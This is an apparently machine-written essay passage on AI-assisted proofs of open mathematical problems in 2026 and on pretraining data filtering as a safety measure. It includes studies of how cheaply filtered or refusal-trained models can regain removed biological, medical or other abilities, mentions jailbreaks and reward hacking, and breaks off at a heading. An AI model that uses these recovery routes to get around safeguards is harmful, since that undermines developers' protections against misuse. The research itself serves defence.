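Recorded interventions may therefore teach a model much of what it would learn by acting. Acting would still let the model choose what to try next, which matters most when an informative event, such as one object hitting another at an unusual angle, is rare in ordinary video. A machine version of the carousel experiment would be needed to test this. One network would choose its actions, an identical network would passively receive the same frames, and both would then be evaluated on a test such as IntPhys2.

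## What AI proofs of open problems show about understanding

A model that works on mathematics can try something and see the result without a body or a camera, because a program can check its proofs step by step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recounts how AI systems solved some of the field's most famous open problems in the six months from May 2026. In May a model from OpenAI resolved the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model, Claude.

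Nobody had proved the hypothesis since Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859, so a memorised proof cannot explain the AI's success. That success may reflect an internal model of the mathematics, or an ability to transfer ideas, depending on how the AI found the proof.

### What the proof establishes

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for $s > 1$ is the sum $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \cdots$ and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on the line where the real part of $s$ is 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

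The zeros determine how far the primes stray from their expected number. Let $\pi(x)$ be the number of primes up to $x$, and let $\mathrm{li}(x) = \int_0^x dt/\ln t$ be the usual smooth estimate of it. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, then for every $x$ from 2,657 upwards

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

There are 78,498 primes below a million. The estimate is about 78,628, which is off by 130 and within the bound of about 550. The proof guarantees the bound for every $x$, while a computer could already confirm it for a particular one. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which play the same role for primes in sequences that rise by a fixed step, such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

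### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Most of what is known about the division of labour comes from a four-page note by Alpöge, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The work started from an older theorem, the version of the hypothesis for function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials instead of whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov's argument for that version relies on counting roots. A nonzero polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ roots, counting repeats. If it vanishes at least $M$ times at each of $N$ points, then $NM \le D$, so $N \le D/M$. For example, if a nonzero polynomial of degree 100 vanishes at least ten times at every point of interest, there are at most ten such points.

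The trick depends on repeated roots, which mathematicians detect by differentiating the polynomial. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so the argument had no clear counterpart for them.

Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two quite different ideas that already worked in a simplified "toy" setting, and he steered the work to the right analogous situation. After that, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe". His example is the substitute for repeated roots. The ideas from the toy setting led him and Claude to consider chains of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain can stand in for one repetition. For a weighted count of primes up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or a thousand lifts for a count up to a million. Alpöge expects this to astonish other mathematicians, though he says that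 in hindsight he cannot see what else the length could be.

The note's timeline covers about six weeks, from a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to the generalized hypothesis on 16 November. Alpöge's preparation took far longer. *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Alpöge recalls planning as a student to attack the problem decades later, and learning every tool he thought it might need.

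Marcus (2026) says in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that this expert guidance was essential and that current AI could not have found the proof alone. The first claim is well supported, but the second is a guess, since nobody has reported how Claude does on the same problem without Alpöge. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), is more careful, saying he does not know how much of the achievement reflects skill with AI systems and how much reflects better models and more computing power.

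The account also comes from a participant who works for the company that sells Claude. Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026) reports that he admitted his note's reference to more than 250,000 written pages was a joke. Marcus had used the figure as evidence that the proof was inelegant.

### How a computer checked 17 million lines

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Lean is a programming language in which each step of an argument must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

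A formal proof can mislead if it proves the wrong statement. For example, someone could define the zeta function carelessly, prove something trivial and name it "Riemann hypothesis". The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore starts with the statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted for Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers by different programmers accepted the result. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The checks ran on an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original could not tamper with them.

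Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the work at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas behind them.

### From a checked proof to a readable one

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, some 220 times shorter than the original. Alpöge had already admitted that his code was full of junk. Six kernels accepted the new proof. A "readable" edition runs to 300,000 lines, four times the length of the compact one. Explanation takes space, so the shortest proof is not necessarily the easiest for people to follow.

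An explanation in ordinary mathematical prose is taking longer. Rubinstein, with help from Claude and two other AI systems, drafted a 265-page guide for the zeta function. It deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Readers must look in the Lean code for the missing arguments. The draft is dated two days after the release. At that point, mathematicians could be sure that the theorem was true but still be far from able to explain it to one another.

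Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage disagrees. In his view, Conrad's attitude belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, which is no longer the case. Throwing the proof away would have helped nobody, and mathematicians can now start reading it.

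### A counterexample that people explained within days

An earlier result, on the Jacobian conjecture, shows what such reading can achieve. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches volume near a point. If it is a nonzero constant, one can undo the map near any point. The conjecture was that a single polynomial map then undoes it everywhere.

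In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5, a model that Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes as at work on the problem during the World Cup final. With $u = 1 + xy$, the map is

$$F(x,y,z) = \big(u^3z + y^2u(4+3xy),\;\; y + 3xu^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\;\; 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z\big)$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to the same point, $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, so it has no inverse. A reader can check the arithmetic by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, had confirmed it with a different proof assistant by 21 July. They also note that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had prompted the question.

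On the same day, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, because the formula by itself looked to him like "a massive miracle". The determinant of such a map could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and in the counterexample they are all zero. The map consists of three polynomials, and a general polynomial of this degree has 120 coefficients, so there are only 360 to adjust. Tao concludes that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the example.

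Others had meanwhile found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it to leave as few coincidences as possible, though a few remarkable ones remain. He replaces ordinary three-dimensional space with a curved three-dimensional shape inside a five-dimensional space. Polynomial changes of variable can straighten this shape back into ordinary space. He then looks for a map on the shape that keeps nearby points apart but brings some distant points together.

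Something must have guided Claude to such a rare object. An internal model of the relevant algebra would be enough, but a partial grasp of the structure combined with a lot of trial and error might be too, and the formula is compatible with both.

### What went in besides scale

Pretraining on a vast amount of text, much of it mathematical, presumably gave Claude its breadth. But developers also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which adds abilities that a pretrained model of the same size lacks. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a pretrained model with rewards only for correct final answers and for keeping to a prescribed format. The model's score on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

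DeepSeek's method has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its weight in training is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Suppose two attempts out of eight are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more likely. If all eight attempts fail, there is no difference to learn from. The pretrained model must therefore succeed occasionally before this method can improve it, which is why scale still matters.

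A checkable reward is a form of shaping. The developer decides to reward valid answers rather than merely fluent or plausible ones, and a proof checker applies rules of inference that people have agreed on over centuries. But this kind of shaping doesn't prescribe a method, and nobody told Claude to use theta lifts. In that respect it is close to what Sutton recommends, because the system discovers for itself how to meet a standard that people set.

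Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics partly because it penalizes small errors that barely affect the pretraining loss. If each step of a proof is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, a proof of $n$ steps is valid with probability $p^n$. For 100 steps, raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the chance of a valid proof from 37% to 90%. The loss would barely change, but the average reward more than doubles. A model is therefore less likely to keep a rule that fails only in rare cases, because a single failure invalidates the whole proof.

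Mathematics also supplies endless practice at little cost, and a good checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, while a confident tone can fool a human judge. Most other fields have no such checker, and even automatic scoring can lead to reward hacking. A score of valid or invalid also doesn't measure clarity. That may be one reason the original Riemann proof contained so much junk, though nobody has shown this.

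The same checkers make large-scale search worthwhile. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents worked on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution for 88 hours. If each attempt at a step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, then 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one success. Without a checker, somebody would have to find the good attempt among thousands of bad ones.

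The proofs of 2026 came from large models combined with rewards, checkers and search, and in Alpöge's case also an expert who chose the direction, so they are not evidence for scaling alone. It is unclear how much each of these contributed, because nobody has repeated the work with one of them removed.

### Following a proof and seeing why it works

A Lean kernel can verify every line of the Riemann proof, but nobody would say that the kernel understands it. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) use this difference between verifying and understanding to argue that a world model is not enough for understanding. A system could represent a proof as a series of states, track which step leads to which, and predict each conclusion correctly. The mathematician Henri Poincaré also wanted to know why the steps of a proof come in one order rather than another, and the system would still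 lack that knowledge.

Their best example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime with remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares. For such a prime $p$, Zagier considers all triples of positive whole numbers with $x^2 + 4yz = p$. For $p = 13$ there are three: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). He gives a rather strange rule that always pairs off all the triples but one, which shows that their number is odd. Swapping $y$ and $z$ is a simpler way to pair them, and because their number is odd, it must also leave a triple unpaired. That triple has $y = z$, so $p = x^2 + (2y)^2$. For $p = 13$ it is (3, 1, 1), which gives $13 = 3^2 + 2^2$.

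Checking this takes a few minutes, but it doesn't explain where the strange rule came from or why anyone would have thought of those triples. Many mathematicians who can verify the proof say they don't understand it. Gupta and Pruthi borrow some tests of understanding from the philosopher Jeremy Avigad. Someone who understands a proof can pick out its key step, explain why it was a natural one to try, and outline the whole strategy.

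Gupta and Pruthi claim only that having a world model would not be enough to pass these tests, not that AI systems must fail them. That seems right for a world model that just tracks valid steps. A richer one might include what each step is for, but they object that adding abstract ideas whenever needed would make the notion of a world model hard to refute.

Finding a proof is different from following one because the finder has to choose each step before knowing where it leads. By Alpöge's account, he and Claude arrived together at theta lifts as a stand-in for repeated roots, and Claude then suggested how long the chain should be, based on each lift's purpose. That suggestion is close to what Avigad's second test requires. The joint work also shows transfer, since it applied an idea from polynomials to whole numbers. The network that predicted orbits showed no comparable transfer when it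 was tested on forces. The evidence would be stronger if Alpöge had not led Claude to the analogy first, and if someone published the failed attempts.

### Is solving a problem a proxy for understanding it?

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), published two months before the Riemann proof, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but argue that solving is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution was a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years until students could learn it. Companies now rush to announce results without isolating the new ideas or properly crediting earlier work. The medallists fear that a large number of results showing only whether statements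 are true or false could damage the conditions in which ideas develop.

The argument in the Fields medallists' letter concerns people's understanding, and it would hold even if machines understood everything. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), a medallist who declined to sign, tells a story that illustrates the argument. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed. While trying, he took differences between successive cubes, then differences of those differences, and discovered that the process ends in a constant. For 1, 8, 27, 64 the differences are 7, 19, 37, then 12, 18, then 6. If a machine had given him the proof, he would have missed this discovery.

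Proofs and Prompts published two replies a week after the statement, in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, answers that standards of understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians routinely build on theorems they haven't digested. That is true, but those mathematicians could usually ask someone who had digested them. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal. But he points out that universities have long rewarded people for producing papers, so he finds it odd to blame machines for producing results efficiently. He also questions the assumption that a system could become extremely good at proving theorems while its understanding lags behind.

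Doğan's doubt leads to the strongest case for machine understanding. Students can recite a proof without understanding it only if someone has already written it. In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving it should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. By that standard, which Tao set in advance, whoever solves it has done something that looks a lot like understanding. The medallists could accept this and still be right about the community, which has a correct proof but so far little insight from it.

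It is reasonable to conclude that Claude can use deep mathematical ideas in new settings, at least with expert direction. How far this ability extends beyond mathematics is a separate question. Williams suggests that a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Two papers from 2025 that found failures

In June 2025 two papers seemed to show that language models lacked understanding even of simple things. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested models that reason at length before answering. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy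 fell to zero. They also reasoned less as they approached that size, though they could have reasoned for longer, and giving them the solution procedure barely helped.

Alex Lawsen replied that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. He also argued that the largest Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models could output, and that models did well when asked for a program that prints the moves. The river-crossing scoring was clearly a mistake. The output limit explains only the failures on the largest Hanoi puzzles, because the 1,023 moves needed for ten discs would have fitted. But a player who knows the rule and gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete all 1,023 without a mistake only 36% of the time, so a collapse on long puzzles is weak evidence about whether the player understands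 the rule.

A later experiment supports that reading. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes over a million moves, without an error. They split the task into single moves and had copies of a small language model vote on each one. The result shows that checking can remove slips, but not that the model worked out the rule, because the researchers supplied the strategy.

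The other paper, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could use concepts that they could define. Marina Mancoridis wrote it with colleagues, including two of the researchers behind the orbit study. In one example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. Across 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, the models gave correct definitions 94% of the time, but they often failed to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. Their failure rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for producing them, on a scale where 0 means no failures and 1 means performance no better than chance.

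Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam designed for people is a fair test of a model only if it misunderstands things in the ways people do. A person who can define a rhyme scheme can nearly always spot a rhyme, so examiners need only ask for the definition. Their argument is a good reason to distrust models' exam scores. But people also misapply definitions they know, particularly in game theory, and rhyme is especially hard for a language model because it processes words as tokens.

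Much stronger models have replaced all those tested in both papers, so the reported rates no longer describe the best systems. Claude's part in a formal proof of 76,000 lines is hard to reconcile with a general inability to sustain long, exact reasoning, although Claude had a checker to catch its mistakes and the models tested on puzzles did not. The proof is also nearly the opposite of a Potemkin, since Claude helped apply a concept in a way no textbook had shown.

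### What forecasters concluded

Most forecasters had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproven for years. According to Mowshowitz, the forecast on Metaculus was still 2035 just before the announcement, and Williams reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. A week before the announcement, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his own forecast for superintelligence, largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics. He had thought it was most of a decade away or more. He now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers in about two years and the top experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the subject on Patel's podcast on 27 November, sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his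 median date for full automation is 2040. Much of AI research resembles mathematics in that a program can score the result, for example by measuring how fast some code runs. Success in mathematics is therefore better evidence for Patel's forecast about AI research than for his forecast about other fields, where results often take months to appear and experts disagree about what counts as good.

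## Models trained without medical knowledge

A model trained on most of the internet also learns things its developer doesn't want it to know, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. Developers usually use post-training to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge stays in the network. Users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Unlearning adjusts a finished model so that it does badly on a chosen subject, but a little further training on that subject usually brings the ability back.

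The alternative is to filter the subject out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how well this works in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They could not train models large enough to have measurable dangerous abilities, so they removed medicine as a harmless stand-in. They wanted models that were bad at medicine but good at everything else, including biology, the subject closest to it.

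### Finding and hiding the medical words

Most filters drop whole documents. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead, because medical knowledge is scattered through other text. For example, an article about indoor farming may mention *E. coli* once. Only about 23% of their documents contained no medical tokens. In the documents a whole-document filter would have removed, about half the tokens were not medical.

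To label tokens, the researchers first applied a sparse autoencoder to Gemma 2, an open model from Google. A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to one recognisable subject. Other language models described each feature and picked out 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. Its neighbours also counted if they activated at least one, so the label covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

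Running this procedure on the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used it to label a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on those labels. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term.

They then compared two ways of using the labels. In the first, called loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but the training algorithm ignores its errors in predicting them. In the second, called removal, a blank marker also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it. Removal leaves gaps in the text but prevents the model from learning some medicine from context, which masking may allow.

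### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on each version of the data. For each filtered model, they estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. The unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the computing power used for the largest model trained with removal, and about 1/30 of that used for the largest model trained on filtered documents.

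If training the filtered model took 7,000 hours, or nearly ten months, an unfiltered model would get equally good at medical text in one hour on the same machines. If the filtered model had been trained with document filtering instead, the unfiltered model would need about 230 hours, or ten days, to match it.

The slowdown grew with scale because filtering changed how fast the medical loss fell. Let $C$ be the computing power used for training. If the medical loss is $aC^{-\alpha}$ without filtering and $bC^{-\beta}$ with it, setting the two equal gives

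$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

Rathi and Radford found that $\beta$ was smaller than $\alpha$, so the slowdown rises with $C$. If $\beta$ were half of $\alpha$, for example, 100 times the computing power would make the slowdown 10 times as large. An unfiltered model is trained on more medical text as its training grows, while a filtered one has only hints in other text and whatever slipped through the filter.

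The figure of 7,000 is less precise than it looks, because it seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the models tested. Training compute grows roughly with the square of model size when the data grow in proportion, so 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would train a model with about 22 million parameters, and the smallest model in the series had 61 million. Loss also exaggerates the effect of filtering on ability, because a model trained without the word "catheter" will give it a tiny probability whatever else it has learned about surgery.

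The researchers therefore also gave their largest models exams. On two sets of questions from medical entrance and licensing exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Their scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects did not noticeably fall, except that token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology.

Token filtering made correct free-response answers to common health questions at least ten times rarer. When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. A model trained with removal explained the difference between a cold and Covid in terms of air temperature. Both answers were fluent, so a user might not notice that the models lacked medical knowledge. A deployed model would need to disclose this or refuse to answer.

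### Biological threats and larger models

Medicine is a broad subject, and 1.8 billion parameters is small by current standards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on knowledge closer to the real concern, using models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. They targeted what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, which covers facts about subjects such as virology and genetic engineering that are not dangerous in themselves but are associated with dangerous knowledge.

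Their filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist. The strictest version removed every document with at least two of them, about 8% of the pretraining set. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the last stage of training to a classifier, which cleared many of them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The result was hard to measure with the standard multiple-choice test, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, and on that version the filtered models scored at about chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' general knowledge.

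The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on 305 million tokens of papers about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards applied after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. They accept that 10,000 steps is not much, and that an attacker who can run 100 can probably run more. They think good data may be harder to get than computing power, since the test and its accompanying documents reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

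Anthropic also tried filtering and got a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%; random guessing would score 25%. Filtering therefore removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy, with no significant loss on other tests. The unfiltered model scored only slightly above chance, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that scored much higher.

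### Inferring or looking up what the filter removed

A filter removes text about a subject, but a capable model may work out part of the subject from the rest of its training data. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) studied this in several domains, most closely in chess. A player is in check when their king is under attack, and they must deal with the threat at once. The researchers trained a model on ordinary games but ignored its errors whenever the player to move was in check, as in Rathi and Radford's masking.

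A chess model trained only on games in which no check occurred gave 48% of its probability to moves that were illegal only because the king was in check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. Among the legal replies, the move it ranked first was the one actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the normally trained model and 30% by chance. Models trained without checks had therefore learned to rank escapes from check nearly as well as normally trained models, without seeing any escapes in training.

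When the researchers started counting the missing errors again, the chess models learned to escape check with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or 3–7.5% including a short warm-up. To test whether trained networks simply learn anything quickly, the researchers also taught the models a scrambled version of the rule. The scrambled rule was no harder for a new model to learn than the real one, but the trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for it. Much of the saving therefore came from what the models had already learned about chess.

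The saving in data also grew as models improved. Marosi and Antal withheld the names of capital cities from models with 7 billion parameters, then returned them at different points in training. When the names were returned at the last three points, one model needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the data that a new model would have needed. It did not reach the required level when they were returned at the three earlier points.

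As models grow, a filtered model falls further behind an unfiltered one on the missing subject, as Rathi and Radford found, but it needs less data to catch up. Transfer, one of the three senses of understanding, works against the filter, because a model that generalises well can fill in more of what the developer left out.

A model can also use information it was never trained on if that information is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology questions along with abstracts that contained the answers, and the models did well. An assistant that can search the web could find such passages itself. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text, stopped the models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained a model on the missing subject and supplied the passage.

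This objection matters most for facts that are easy to find. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can search for a dangerous document can read it without the model's help. A model could still help that person understand the document or combine it with others, and the test didn't measure that.

### How much data brings the subject back?

The amount of training needed to undo a filter varies widely between studies. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran their own version of the medical experiment with models of up to about a billion parameters. They trained each filtered model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The largest model, pretrained on about 20 billion tokens, needed only 100,000 more after document filtering and 230,000 more after token filtering.

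Glarou and Jaggi also slowed recovery by taking one step in the opposite direction after every 50 ordinary training steps, to make medical text less probable. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, about 20 times as many as with document filtering alone but still only the length of a few dozen books. Its general loss was almost the same as an unfiltered model's.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of human language. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which lowered performance most on viruses that infect humans. The effect again grew with model size. But training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance, which cost about $80 in computing time for the largest model (3 billion parameters).

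| Study | Withheld subject | Largest model | What it took to undo the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion | 0.10–0.23 million tokens to match the loss on medical papers |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | About $80 of computing time to restore performance |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biological threats | 6.9 billion | More than 305 million tokens, judged by questions about facts |
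| Marosi and Antal | The programming language Rust | 7 billion | To close half the gap in predicting Rust terms, 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy |

Much of the gap between the first and third rows probably comes from their different measures. A model can lower its loss on medical papers quickly by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it has to learn facts more or less one at a time, so a quick recovery in loss doesn't show that it has become competent in medicine. The Rust experiment also tested practical skill by checking how often the models' code compiled. When the missing text returned, the rate was 18% for the filtered model and 45% for the unfiltered one. After further training on ordinary data, equal to 13% of its original training, the filtered model reached 37%, while the unfiltered one stood at 41%.

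Filtering appears to make misuse harder, and more so than unlearning does. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing filtering by removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a standard unlearning method. But someone with the weights, the right data and a modest budget can still restore a filtered ability. This weakness matters much less for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer controls any further training.

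### Does a model need to know a danger to avoid it?

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model with no medical knowledge is worse at recognising medical questions, and so at refusing them. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary requests, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

Models trained with removal refused the new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing ordinary requests notably more often. This benefit depended on the method. Models trained with masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model, and the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

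The researchers suggest that the task becomes easy after removal because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In a further test that fits this explanation, small models trained with token filtering could still separate medical text from other text, but were worse than unfiltered models at telling neurology from infectious disease. Such a model could learn to refuse all medical questions, but would have trouble following a rule that allowed one branch of medicine and forbade another.

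The objection is stronger for toxic language. Earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising it, and O'Brien and colleagues cite two in which filtering harmful text sometimes made models easier to trick. Insults use ordinary words, so a model cannot identify them by unfamiliar vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which a model can pick up from almost any part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Filtering is therefore more suited to shaping capabilities than dispositions, although Chen and colleagues suggest also trying it on text about misaligned AI.

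### The same knowledge serves doctors and defenders

Medicine was a convenient stand-in for the knowledge that worries developers, because removing it from an experimental model harms nobody. In a real product the loss would be serious, and much of the knowledge that worries developers is also useful. Vaccine makers need a lot of the same knowledge as a weapons maker, and people who protect computer networks have to understand attacks. A filter on training data can't distinguish between these users because it is applied before anyone uses the model.

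Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. The developer could make the complete model by training the filtered one on the missing text, which would take much less training than starting again. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer could instead leave the model filtered and let trusted users' versions read from a restricted library. The model's ability to use supplied documents would then be an advantage.

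Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose training one network whose knowledge of sensitive subjects can be switched on or off. The network has a main part and a small module for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. When training reaches a virology text, the algorithm always updates the virology module but updates the main part only some of the time, so the specialised knowledge collects in the module. The developer can then switch the module off for most users and on for a vaccine laboratory.

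In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. One training run could replace five separate ones. The researchers tested resistance to further training with only about half a million tokens per subject, so they have not shown that the method would stop a determined attacker.

All these schemes require someone to decide who is trustworthy, and professional credentials are not enough. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Still, a developer that withholds the knowledge by default has to judge only the few people who ask for it, instead of monitoring every user.

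### Errors in the labels

Every filter misses some of what it should remove. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their own labels on 11% of tokens, and those labels were imperfect too. Filtering became much less effective when they added random errors, and even a small increase did a lot of damage when the labels were otherwise good.

Marosi and Antal's results indicate how much a leak matters. Let $f$ be the share of a subject's examples that still count in training. Let $r$ be the odds of a correct response from a model trained on none of the examples, divided by the odds from one trained on all of them. With a leak, the ratio becomes roughly

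$$f + (1-f)\,r$$

In the chess experiments, $r$ was about 0.13 for weaker models and 0.014 for stronger ones. A 3% leak raises the ratio to 0.16 for the weaker models, which is hardly a difference, but to 0.044 for the stronger ones, which triples their odds of a correct response. If other subjects behave like chess, developers will need more accurate filters as their models improve. The formula worked well for check and for capital cities, but other skills needed an adjustment fitted to the data.

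A developer can compensate by removing any text that looks even slightly suspicious. Rathi and Radford found that this works if the model is large enough to learn the other subjects from the remaining text, but it made their models somewhat worse at everything. Roland and colleagues report that their modules remove an ability far better than filtering does when only part of the sensitive text is labeled.

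It is also hard to know in advance which classifier will filter well. Chen and colleagues tested classifiers on artificial documents, and the one that did best needed too much compute to run on everything. They tried it instead as a second check on documents that a classifier needing less compute had flagged. With this check added, the trained model's score on weapons questions went up slightly instead of down. The test results were probably a poor guide because the artificial documents were too unlike real ones.

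### What developers have disclosed

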